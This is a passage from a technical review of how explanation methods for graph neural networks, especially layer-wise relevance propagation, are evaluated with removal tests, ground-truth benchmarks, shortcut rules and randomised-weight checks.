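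LRP-0 is the only rule available for SchNet, so any advantage over node scores comes from the walks. Using walks instead of node scores increased the lead over a random order by 3% for the energy and 45% for the dipole moment. Schnake and colleagues suggest that the dipole moment may depend on interactions over longer distances.

### A less favourable comparison

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* used a simpler removal test and got worse results for GNN-LRP. Its Fidelity+ score is the drop in the predicted probability of the correct class after removing the parts a method marks as important. Fidelity− is the drop after keeping only those parts, so lower is better. The Fidelity+ scores below are for explanations that cover 30% of the graph.

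| Dataset | GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer | SubgraphX | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-Twitter (sentiment) | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Graph-SST2 (sentiment) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Graph-SST5 (sentiment) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| BA-2motif | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

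In the survey, GNN-LRP ranked first only on BA-Shapes and did worse than random choice on BBBP. It also scored below GNN-GI on all three sentiment datasets, whereas Schnake and colleagues found it slightly ahead on their own sentiment data. The two studies used different networks and different procedures, with the survey removing all the marked parts at once, and neither study shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

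SubgraphX leads partly because it finds its explanations by a procedure close to the test itself, searching for an important subgraph by hiding parts of the graph and measuring the change in output.

The results may also depend on the kind of network. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) point out that the survey tested explanations on only a simple graph convolution network, while their comparison covers eight network designs.

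Fidelity scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers use the names inconsistently. For example, *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* first describes Fidelity+ as the effect of removing the important parts, but then defines it by how well the important parts alone preserve the prediction.

### Subgraph relevance and changing graphs

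In their 2022 paper on subgraph relevance, Xiong and colleagues ran the activation and pruning tasks on MUTAG and on the sentiment dataset Graph-SST2. They scored the two classes of each dataset separately, which gives eight comparisons. LRP outperformed GNNExplainer, a gradient map and Grad-CAM in six of them.

That count uses the best value of α, the weight given to walks that are partly outside the subgraph. Xiong and colleagues leave a procedure for choosing it to future work. Choosing α after seeing the scores makes the result look better than a user could expect. Only LRP and GNNExplainer seem to have had an α to tune, so the comparison with the other two methods is less fair.

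Xie and colleagues tested their version of LRP for changing graphs on six datasets, including road traffic, emails and links between Reddit communities. They hid between 10% and 50% of the nodes, starting with those each method ranked most relevant, and measured how much the predictions got worse. LRP's ranking had the largest effect on most datasets, and on the rest its effect was comparable to that of sensitivity analysis and gradient times input. They show these results only as curves and don't compare them with hiding nodes in random order.

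Their ε is so small (0.0001) that any advantage LRP has over gradient times input probably comes from the recurrent unit, not the graph layers.

Xie and colleagues also added 20% more edges at random and measured how much the explanations changed. By this measure, LRP was less stable than sensitivity analysis. They describe LRP as more stable than gradient times input, but on the traffic dataset PeMS08 its explanations changed slightly more (0.160 against 0.157). Adding so many edges can also change what the network computes, so a changed explanation isn't necessarily a fault.

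### Graphs unlike any in the training data

Deleting an atom or a bond often leaves something that isn't a molecule, which is why Baldassarre and Azizpour altered their molecules by hand. Networks aren't trained on these invalid structures, so their output may change for that reason alone. The score then combines the importance of the deleted part with the effect of giving the network an input unlike its training data.

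In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) found this problem in MUTAG. When they gave a trained network only the explanatory fragments of toxic molecules, its internal representations were closer to those of non-toxic molecules, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic, although they were valid toxic ones.

They also included three artificial explanations in their comparisons. "Truth" marks the edges of the known answer, "Inverse" marks all other edges, and "Random" assigns scores by chance. The faithfulness score compares the network's prediction from the explanation alone with its original prediction. Inverse had by far the best faithfulness score on MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs, and Random had the best on BA-2motif.

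*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives a similar example from BA-2motif, comparing the true motif with a wrong explanation that contains no information about the label. Their Fidelity+ scores were almost equal (−0.012 and −0.010), and the difference between Fidelity+ and Fidelity− was higher for the wrong explanation (0.042) than for the true motif (0.024). The paper proposes corrected scores, calculated by deleting only a random share of the edges at a time, which keeps the damaged graphs closer to the originals. The corrected difference was 0.167 for the true motif and −0.095 for the wrong explanation.

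### Training the network on the damaged graphs

Amara and colleagues propose a different remedy, which lets the network get used to incomplete graphs before the test:

1. Rank the edges of every training and test graph by the explanation.
2. Remove the top 10% from each graph.
3. Continue training the network on the reduced training graphs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The GInX score is 1 minus this accuracy.
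5. Repeat with larger shares of the edges, up to 90%.

If accuracy falls even after the extra training, the removed edges contained information that the network could not get elsewhere. A second score, EdgeRank, checks whether the most informative edges come first:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8.

A 0.3 fall in accuracy after removing the first 10% of edges adds 0.3 to the score. The same fall between 80% and 90% removal adds only 0.06.

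Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains either house or grid motifs. Without extra training, accuracy fell even when they removed edges outside the motifs. With extra training, removing those edges had no effect, while removing the motif edges made accuracy fall sharply after the first 10%.

They then tested common explanation methods on six datasets. Integrated gradients (IG), Grad-CAM and a method that hides one part at a time generally removed edges that were less informative than randomly chosen ones. GNNExplainer did better, roughly matching Random and Truth. The comparison doesn't include LRP. The results for gradient methods are a reason to test LRP this way, especially LRP-0, but they are not evidence about walks or the gamma rule.

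The result is also weak evidence against gradient methods, because on every dataset except Benzene, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the true ones. A test that barely separates the correct answer from chance is of little use for judging methods that score near either. Amara and colleagues attribute this similarity to correlations among edges, since removing a few informative edges can be enough to break a pattern.

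A deeper difficulty is that further training produces a different network. Suppose two groups of edges contain the same information and the original network used only one of them. If an explanation correctly marks that group and the test removes it, the network can learn to use the other group. Accuracy then stays the same, and the correct explanation gets a poor score. The test therefore measures whether the edges are informative about the label, which isn't always the same as whether the original network relied on them.

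### Agreement with ground-truth tests

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* reports both kinds of test on BA-Shapes for several methods, including GNN-LRP, and the rankings nearly agree. When the explanations were compared with the planted houses, the order from best to worst was GNN-LRP, GNNExplainer, GNN-GI, PGExplainer (which trains one model to choose edges for many graphs) and DeepLift (which compares activations with those for a reference input). In the removal test, the order was the same except that GNN-GI and PGExplainer swapped places.

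The agreement is weaker on BA-2motif. In their 2023 paper on walk search, Xiong and colleagues needed clearly fewer edges to recover the motifs with LRP walks than with GNNExplainer. In the survey's removal test, both methods scored about the same as random choice. The two studies explained different networks, so the difference in results may not come from the tests alone. The same caution applies to Higgins and colleagues' planted pathway, where LRP outperformed GNNExplainer by a much wider margin than in most of Schnake and colleagues' removal tests.

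The strongest agreement between removal tests and ground truth comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. They measured how often an explanation alone preserved the prediction (sufficiency) and how often removing it changed the prediction (necessity), then combined the two rates into one score. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a filtered version of MUTAG, this score ranked the explanation methods in the same order as their F1 scores against the ground truth.

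The comparison covered only four methods, however, and LRP was not one of them. Two random orders of four methods agree completely one time in 24, so three perfect matches are unlikely to be luck. But Tan and colleagues' own method, which optimises both sufficiency and necessity, ranked first each time. The networks were also about 98% accurate on all three datasets, so they had probably learned something close to the intended rule, which makes agreement more likely.

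Other studies, which also did not test LRP, found conflicts between faithfulness and agreement with the ground truth. In *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020), GNNExplainer matched the ground truth better than a gradient method on every dataset, but the gradient method was more faithful on Tree-Cycles. Amara and colleagues found that faithfulness rankings generally did not match ground-truth rankings, as expected if strange inputs distort the faithfulness scores.

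Removal tests and comparisons with ground truth can disagree even without that distortion, because removing part of a pattern can be enough to change the prediction. In Tan and colleagues' filtered MUTAG data, removing the edges chosen by the method CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 96% of the molecules, but those edges included only 39% of the ground truth. Removing part of the ground truth can also have little effect if another part supports the same prediction. For example, if a person has two sick neighbours and either could have infected them, deleting one neighbour may leave the prediction almost unchanged, although a ground truth based on the possible sources of infection would include both.

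## When the known rule is not what the network learned

Comparing an explanation with the ground truth tests the network and the explanation method together. A faithful explanation gets a low score if the network ignores the rule, and an unfaithful one can get a high score if the correct nodes stand out for reasons unrelated to the network. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph networks, makes the same point about agreement with human reasoning. It's impossible to tell from the score whether low agreement comes from the explanation method or from the network having learned correlations that people would not use.

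Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer set out this problem for graph networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), where they describe five pitfalls.

### Five pitfalls

A network that sorts graphs by whether they contain motif A or motif B can answer "A" by default and detect only B. The summary of pitfalls in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) explains that motif A then plays no part in the network's reasoning, so an explanation method can't be expected to find it. Suppose the score for A is 2 − 4b, where b is 1 if the network detects motif B and 0 otherwise. A graph with motif A scores 2, all of it from the bias. If LRP assigns that relevance to the bias itself, every node gets zero. If the program instead spreads it evenly over 25 nodes, a five-node motif gets 20%, the same as any other five nodes. BA-2motif allows this shortcut, because a network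 that detects houses can call every other graph a cycle.

Redundant evidence is another problem. If the motif is a three-by-three grid, a network might recognise it by its centre, a node whose four neighbours have three edges each. A faithful explanation would then mark only the centre and those neighbours, five of the nine nodes. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a related case, where several explanations are correct but the benchmark accepts only one.

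Some ground truths are also easy to find without the network. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods on Ying and colleagues' synthetic datasets, and the best was personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from the target reaches them. PageRank doesn't use the trained network, so its success can't be due to faithfulness.

A poorly trained network may not have learned the rule at all, as may have happened in Higgins and colleagues' single-node task.

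Finally, the network's design can force it to use parts of the graph that the rule does not use. In a network with two rounds of message passing and no self-connections, a person's own immunity can affect that person's prediction only by travelling to a neighbour and back. A faithful edge score therefore marks the edge to the neighbour, even though the rule involves only the person.

Faber and his co-authors recommended better synthetic data rather than replacing ground truth with removal tests. They had already argued in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020) that removing a single node or edge can change a graph drastically.

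### Three replacement benchmarks

They proposed three datasets. Infection is the shortest-path task that He and colleagues later used, and Negative Evidence, which their code calls "saturation", is the red-or-blue task from the same later work. In Community, the network must identify the community a node belongs to.

Chaszczewicz reports that GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer (which fits a probabilistic model to the network's predictions) did not do well on these three datasets. Gradient-based methods had mixed results, and none did well on all three. *GraphFramEx* lists saliency, occlusion (which deletes one edge and records the change in output), IG, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer as the methods compared, but not LRP. It also reports network accuracies of 0.81 to 1.00, so some mismatches could still have come from a network's mistakes.

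The pitfalls apply to LRP as much as to any other method, because they concern the network and the data. The results carry over less well:

- On Negative Evidence, occlusion gives the same scores as LRP-0 and IG in the one-layer linear network that He and colleagues used, so LRP-0 would do exactly as well as the other two.
- On Infection, the network has several nonlinear layers, and LRP can differ from the methods in the comparison. The evidence for LRP on this task is He and colleagues' later search for walks.
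- On Community, none of the published scores can stand in for LRP's.

Saturation should also affect LRP less than some gradient methods. If a network uses a sigmoid to turn a score of 5 into a probability, the probability is 0.993 and its gradient is about 35 times smaller than at a score of 0.5. LRP usually starts from the score itself, so the flat part of the sigmoid doesn't affect it. With only two classes, the sigmoid shrinks all the gradients for one prediction by the same factor, so it changes comparisons between predictions but not the ranking of edges within one.

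The new datasets did not remove every pitfall. *Distill n' Explain* (2023) ranked nodes using only the graph's normalised edge matrix, squared to cover two steps. This ranking was 93.0% accurate on Community and 99.6% on Negative Evidence. FastDnX, the paper's own method, scored 94.0% and 99.5%, so its use of the network added almost nothing. On older benchmarks, the same ranking scored from 90.4% on Tree-Grids to 99.9% on BA-Grids.

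Longa and colleagues followed Faber's recommendations when they designed their datasets. As Chaszczewicz reports, the best method varied by dataset, and methods that worked for some network designs failed for others. Some designs may be harder to explain. The designs may also have learned different rules from the same data.

### More than one correct rule

The house motif in BA-Shapes contains several smaller patterns that are enough for a correct prediction. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* tested a three-layer graph convolution network by giving it only part of the graph around a node. For nodes in the middle row of the house, the network predicted the right class in nearly all cases, whether it was given the whole motif, only the square at the bottom, or only the triangle at the top. Entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is, was similarly low for all three.

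The house was also not always the most informative input. For middle nodes, the average entropy was 0.96 with the house and 0.93 with everything within the network's reach. For top nodes, it was 1.21 with the house and 1.25 with the node alone. The paper proposes testing several candidate motifs on the trained network and using the best one as the ground truth. This bases the ground truth on the network's behavior, but the isolated motifs may be unlike its training data.

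Overlap with the house also did not reliably indicate whether an explanation preserved the prediction. GNNExplainer's six-edge explanations for top nodes had an average recall of 0.65, but the network changed its prediction for 66% of those nodes when given only the six edges.

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), found a second rule in three of four synthetic datasets. In BA-2motif, every graph with a cycle averages exactly 2 edges per node and every graph with a house averages 2.08, so a threshold between these values separates the classes perfectly. A threshold on the average number of edges per node also works for a dataset of graphs with and without grids, and for one where the network has to tell whether a grid and a house are both present.

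A very simple network can use this rule. BA-2motif graphs have 25 nodes, so these averages correspond to 25 and 26 edges. In the network, every node has a feature of 1 and adds up its neighbours' features, and the readout sums the results and subtracts 51. Each edge counts twice, so the score is 50 − 51 = −1 for a graph with a cycle and 52 − 51 = 1 for one with a house. The network classifies every graph correctly by counting edges, without detecting either motif.

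If the bias receives its own share, LRP gives each edge of a house graph a relevance of 2. The house has 6 of the 26 edges, so it gets 23% of the edge relevance. A node's score is its number of edges, whether or not it is in the house, so a node outside the house with five edges ranks above every node in it. The explanation fails the benchmark even though it is correct for this network.

Fontanesi and colleagues trained three designs on each dataset, and all of them reached an accuracy of 1. The graph echo state network (GESN) leaves its message-passing weights untrained, while GIN and a graph convolution (GC) learn theirs. They then compared the explanations with two ground truths, the motif and the nodes with more than three edges. These are the ROC AUC scores for BA-2motif:

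| Network | IG, motif | IG, many edges | CAM, motif | CAM, many edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |

CAM scores each node by how much its final-layer values contribute to the output, as LRP does when it propagates relevance back through a linear readout. The comparison doesn't include LRP.

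Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that GESN learned to use the number of edges, while GIN and GC learned the motifs. The scores support this for GESN and GIN, but for GC both methods match the second ground truth better. On the dataset with and without grids, IG and CAM give opposite results for GIN. IG's agreement rises from 0.863 for the motif to 1.0 for nodes with many edges, while CAM's falls from 0.954 to 0.822. The researchers suggest that gradients favour well-connected nodes when the features carry no information.

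That disagreement shows that the study's reasoning is circular, because it infers each network's rule from explanations made by the methods whose reliability is in question. The study proves that the data allow a second rule, since a threshold on the average is enough, but its evidence about which network used which rule is weaker.

An independent check would be to add an edge between two distant ordinary nodes of a cycle graph, giving it 26 edges but still no house. A network that counts edges would misclassify this graph as containing a house. Training on many such graphs, correctly labelled, would prevent the network from relying on this shortcut.

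In the fourth dataset, HouseColors, the label depends on whether a house is green or blue, and the average number of edges has the same range in both classes. IG and CAM scored at least 0.947 for all three networks. GNNExplainer scored only 0.517 for GIN, close to the score of a random ranking. Since IG and CAM both scored about 0.99 for GIN, the low score is more likely due to GNNExplainer than to the network.

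### Why accuracy doesn't settle it

Matching an oracle's accuracy does not prove that a network uses the known rule, although people often argue that it does. Xiong and colleagues' outbreak network came within a percentage point of their oracle's accuracy. This shows that the network has nearly all the information needed for its predictions, but not where it gets that information.

Suppose a person catches a disease if their neighbour is sick, and every sick neighbour in the data also has a fever. Sickness and fever are both coded as +1 or −1, and the network's score is a weighted sum of the two. Any positive weights give perfect accuracy. To break the link, we can assign fever at random, so that it matches sickness only half the time:

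| Weight on sickness | Weight on fever | Original accuracy | Accuracy with random fever | LRP's share for sickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Accuracy on the original data doesn't distinguish these networks. Accuracy on the altered data exposes the two that mainly follow fever, but the network with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 still has perfect accuracy. LRP correctly gives fever 30% of the relevance in that network, but a benchmark based on the rule would count this as an error. Detecting fever's influence requires checking the network's score as well as its class. Switching fever from +1 to −1 lowers the score by 0.6.

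The outbreak network would need a different alteration. Message passing can go back and forth over the same contact, so a network may learn to count walks that start at a carrier. Some of these walks go to another contact and back to the carrier before reaching the person. The more contacts a carrier has, the more such walks there are, even when the extra contacts can't affect that person's risk. One could give a carrier several new contacts who have no other contacts. The person's true chance of infection would stay the same, so a large change in the network's score would show that it uses something other than the chains.

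These tests cover only shortcuts that somebody has thought of. *GNNInterpreter* can help find others by generating graphs that the network assigns to a class with a score near 1. The method needs no ground truth, and running it several times can reveal more than one pattern. However, a generated graph shows what can trigger a class, which may not be what decided the prediction for a real graph.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut deliberately. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) introduces the MixMotif dataset, in which the type of base graph can be correlated with the type of motif. A network trained on the biased version can use the base graph, so a good explanation should reveal that bias. But PGExplainer gave similar explanations for the biased and unbiased networks, and both sets closely matched the motifs.

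PGExplainer did well on the biased network by the usual score, but its agreement with the motifs is no evidence of faithfulness if that agreement hardly changes when the network does. However, the correct explanation of the biased network is not known exactly, and the network may have used both the motif and the base graph. *BAGEL* also warns that it isn't always easy to inject a correlation that changes a model's decision. Anyone who repeats the experiment with LRP should therefore first swap the base graphs and confirm that the predictions change.

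### Networks whose computation is known

We can be certain what rule a network has learned if the network is simple enough to work out by hand. Borile and colleagues' handwritten link predictor was one example, and LRP gave sensible results on it.

Linear networks are a broader class. He et al. prove that if a graph network is linear and has no biases, the gradient for an edge in one layer equals the change in output from removing that edge from that layer. Removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their gradients. An edge's gradient is the relevance that LRP-0 passes along it, so LRP-0 is exactly right for deletions within a single layer.

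In trained nonlinear networks, He and colleagues found that the two kinds of score remained very similar on the infection task. They also varied the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 across the whole network and checked whether its gradient changed sign. The sign changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification. The gradient at the actual graph may therefore give the wrong direction for the effect of deleting an edge completely. Finding infection paths is a node classification task, so LRP-0's success there may not extend to graph classification tasks such as predicting mutagenicity.

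A small nonlinear network shows how the choice of rule matters even when nothing about the computation is in doubt. Let *a* and *b* be 1 if a person's first and second neighbours are sick, and 0 if they are healthy. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − h₂.

The output is 1 if at least one neighbour is sick and 0 otherwise, which is exactly the infection rule for someone who isn't immune. If only the first neighbour is sick, LRP-0 gives that neighbour a relevance of 1. If both are sick, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, and the results depend on the method:

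| Method | First neighbour | Second neighbour | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamma (γ = 1), bias in the denominator | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Z-plus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| IG, baseline of zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

In the first row, h₁ gives each neighbour +1 and h₂ gives each −1. These contributions cancel, so LRP-0 gives every neighbour zero relevance even though the network follows the rule perfectly.

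The zeros are accurate in one sense, because removing either neighbour leaves the output at 1. But removing both lowers it to 0, and an explanation that omits both neighbours is useless to someone who wants to know where the infection came from. We can work out the effect of every deletion from the computation, but not how to divide the credit between two causes when either would have been enough, so a fair test has to specify that division in advance.

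For more realistic tasks, researchers can train networks whose rules people can read. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) limits each node to a small set of states, then replaces the neural network in every combine step with a decision tree. Each branch checks a simple condition, such as whether a node has more than a certain number of neighbours in a given state.

On the PROTEINS dataset, where the task is to recognise enzymes, the final tree only counts the nodes that represent certain chemical structures and does not use the connections between them. An explanation that highlighted a connected region of the protein would misdescribe this model, even if it looked convincing to a biologist.

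LRP could be tested on the version that still contains neural networks, using the trees as the standard for comparison. The trees would first have to reproduce that version's states closely, since pruning can change what the model computes. LRP would also need a rule for propagating relevance through the step that turns continuous values into discrete states. A good result would apply most directly to networks of this unusual design, which Müller and colleagues built to be readable.

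### Randomised weights

A check that takes less work is to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and explain its predictions again. If the explanations stay the same, they can't depend on what the network learned. Chaszczewicz describes how Adebayo and colleagues ran this check on image classifiers in 2018 and also trained networks on random labels. Only two of the explanation methods they tested fully passed. Several others produced convincing pictures of a handwritten zero for a network that did no better than guessing.

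Graph networks seem open to the same problem, because the edges shape the relevance whatever the network's weights are. If a network has no ReLU or biases, every node has the same feature, and each round multiplies by one positive number, then LRP's score for a node is proportional to the number of walks from that node to the target. If the edges have weights, the score is proportional to the total weight of those walks. Any other positive numbers would give the same ranking. This is essentially the ranking by the edge matrix that scored 93.0% on Community, so LRP might score well there on a network that had learned nothing.

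Real networks have mixed weights and varied features, so the effect has to be measured, by computing the same ground-truth score for a trained network and for several randomised copies of it. A trained score of 0.95 means little if the random copies average 0.93, and much more if they average 0.5. The comparison should cover each propagation rule separately, because z-plus ignores negative contributions and may therefore follow the number of walks more closely than LRP-0.

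Failing the check doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights. Chaszczewicz cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that some combinations of task and network design produce sensible-looking explanations even with random weights. On a graph where the correct nodes are also the best connected, a method that responds to every weight could still rank them first by accident. Changing the task so that the correct nodes are poorly connected would show whether this happened.

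### When a ground-truth test is informative

*GraphFramEx* distinguishes between explaining a phenomenon and explaining a model. A biologist who uses LRP to find disease genes needs both the network and the explanation to be right, so any mismatch with the truth matters. Someone who wants to know whether LRP is faithful needs to rule out the network as the cause. For this second purpose, a ground-truth test is informative under the following conditions:

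1. **The network can represent the rule.** With identical node features, an ordinary message-passing network can't tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles, because every node has two neighbours with two neighbours each. It would be unfair to expect an explanation to mark the triangles.
2. **No other rule fits the data equally well**, or the test accepts every rule that does. A search for simple alternatives should include the number of nodes and edges, which was enough to solve BA-2motif.
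3. **The network follows the rule on altered graphs.** The researchers should change the supposed cause and the likely shortcuts separately, and record the scores as well as the predicted classes.
4. **The prediction rests on something present in the graph.** If one class is the default, the test should leave it out or expect the relevance to go to the bias.
5. **Methods that ignore the learned weights do badly.** These include PageRank, the size of the input features and LRP on randomised networks.
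6. **The ground truth matches the kind of score.** It should specify whether it concerns nodes, edges or walks, whether evidence against the prediction counts, and how to share credit between redundant causes.

*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) helps with the first condition. The method starts with real molecules and colours each atom by element, then repeatedly recolours each atom based on its neighbours' colours. This procedure, called Weisfeiler–Leman colouring, separates any two graphs that an ordinary message-passing network can separate. The method searches for colours that distinguish the classes, keeps the molecules where this works, and uses the corresponding part of each molecule as the ground truth.

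The first release has 15 datasets, and the code can generate more than 2,000 others. The patterns come from real molecules, and a suitable network can learn them. But several patterns may distinguish the same two classes, and the network may use any of them, so Fontanesi and colleagues call their motifs a proxy for the ground truth. A test of LRP on these datasets would still need altered molecules to show which pattern the network uses.
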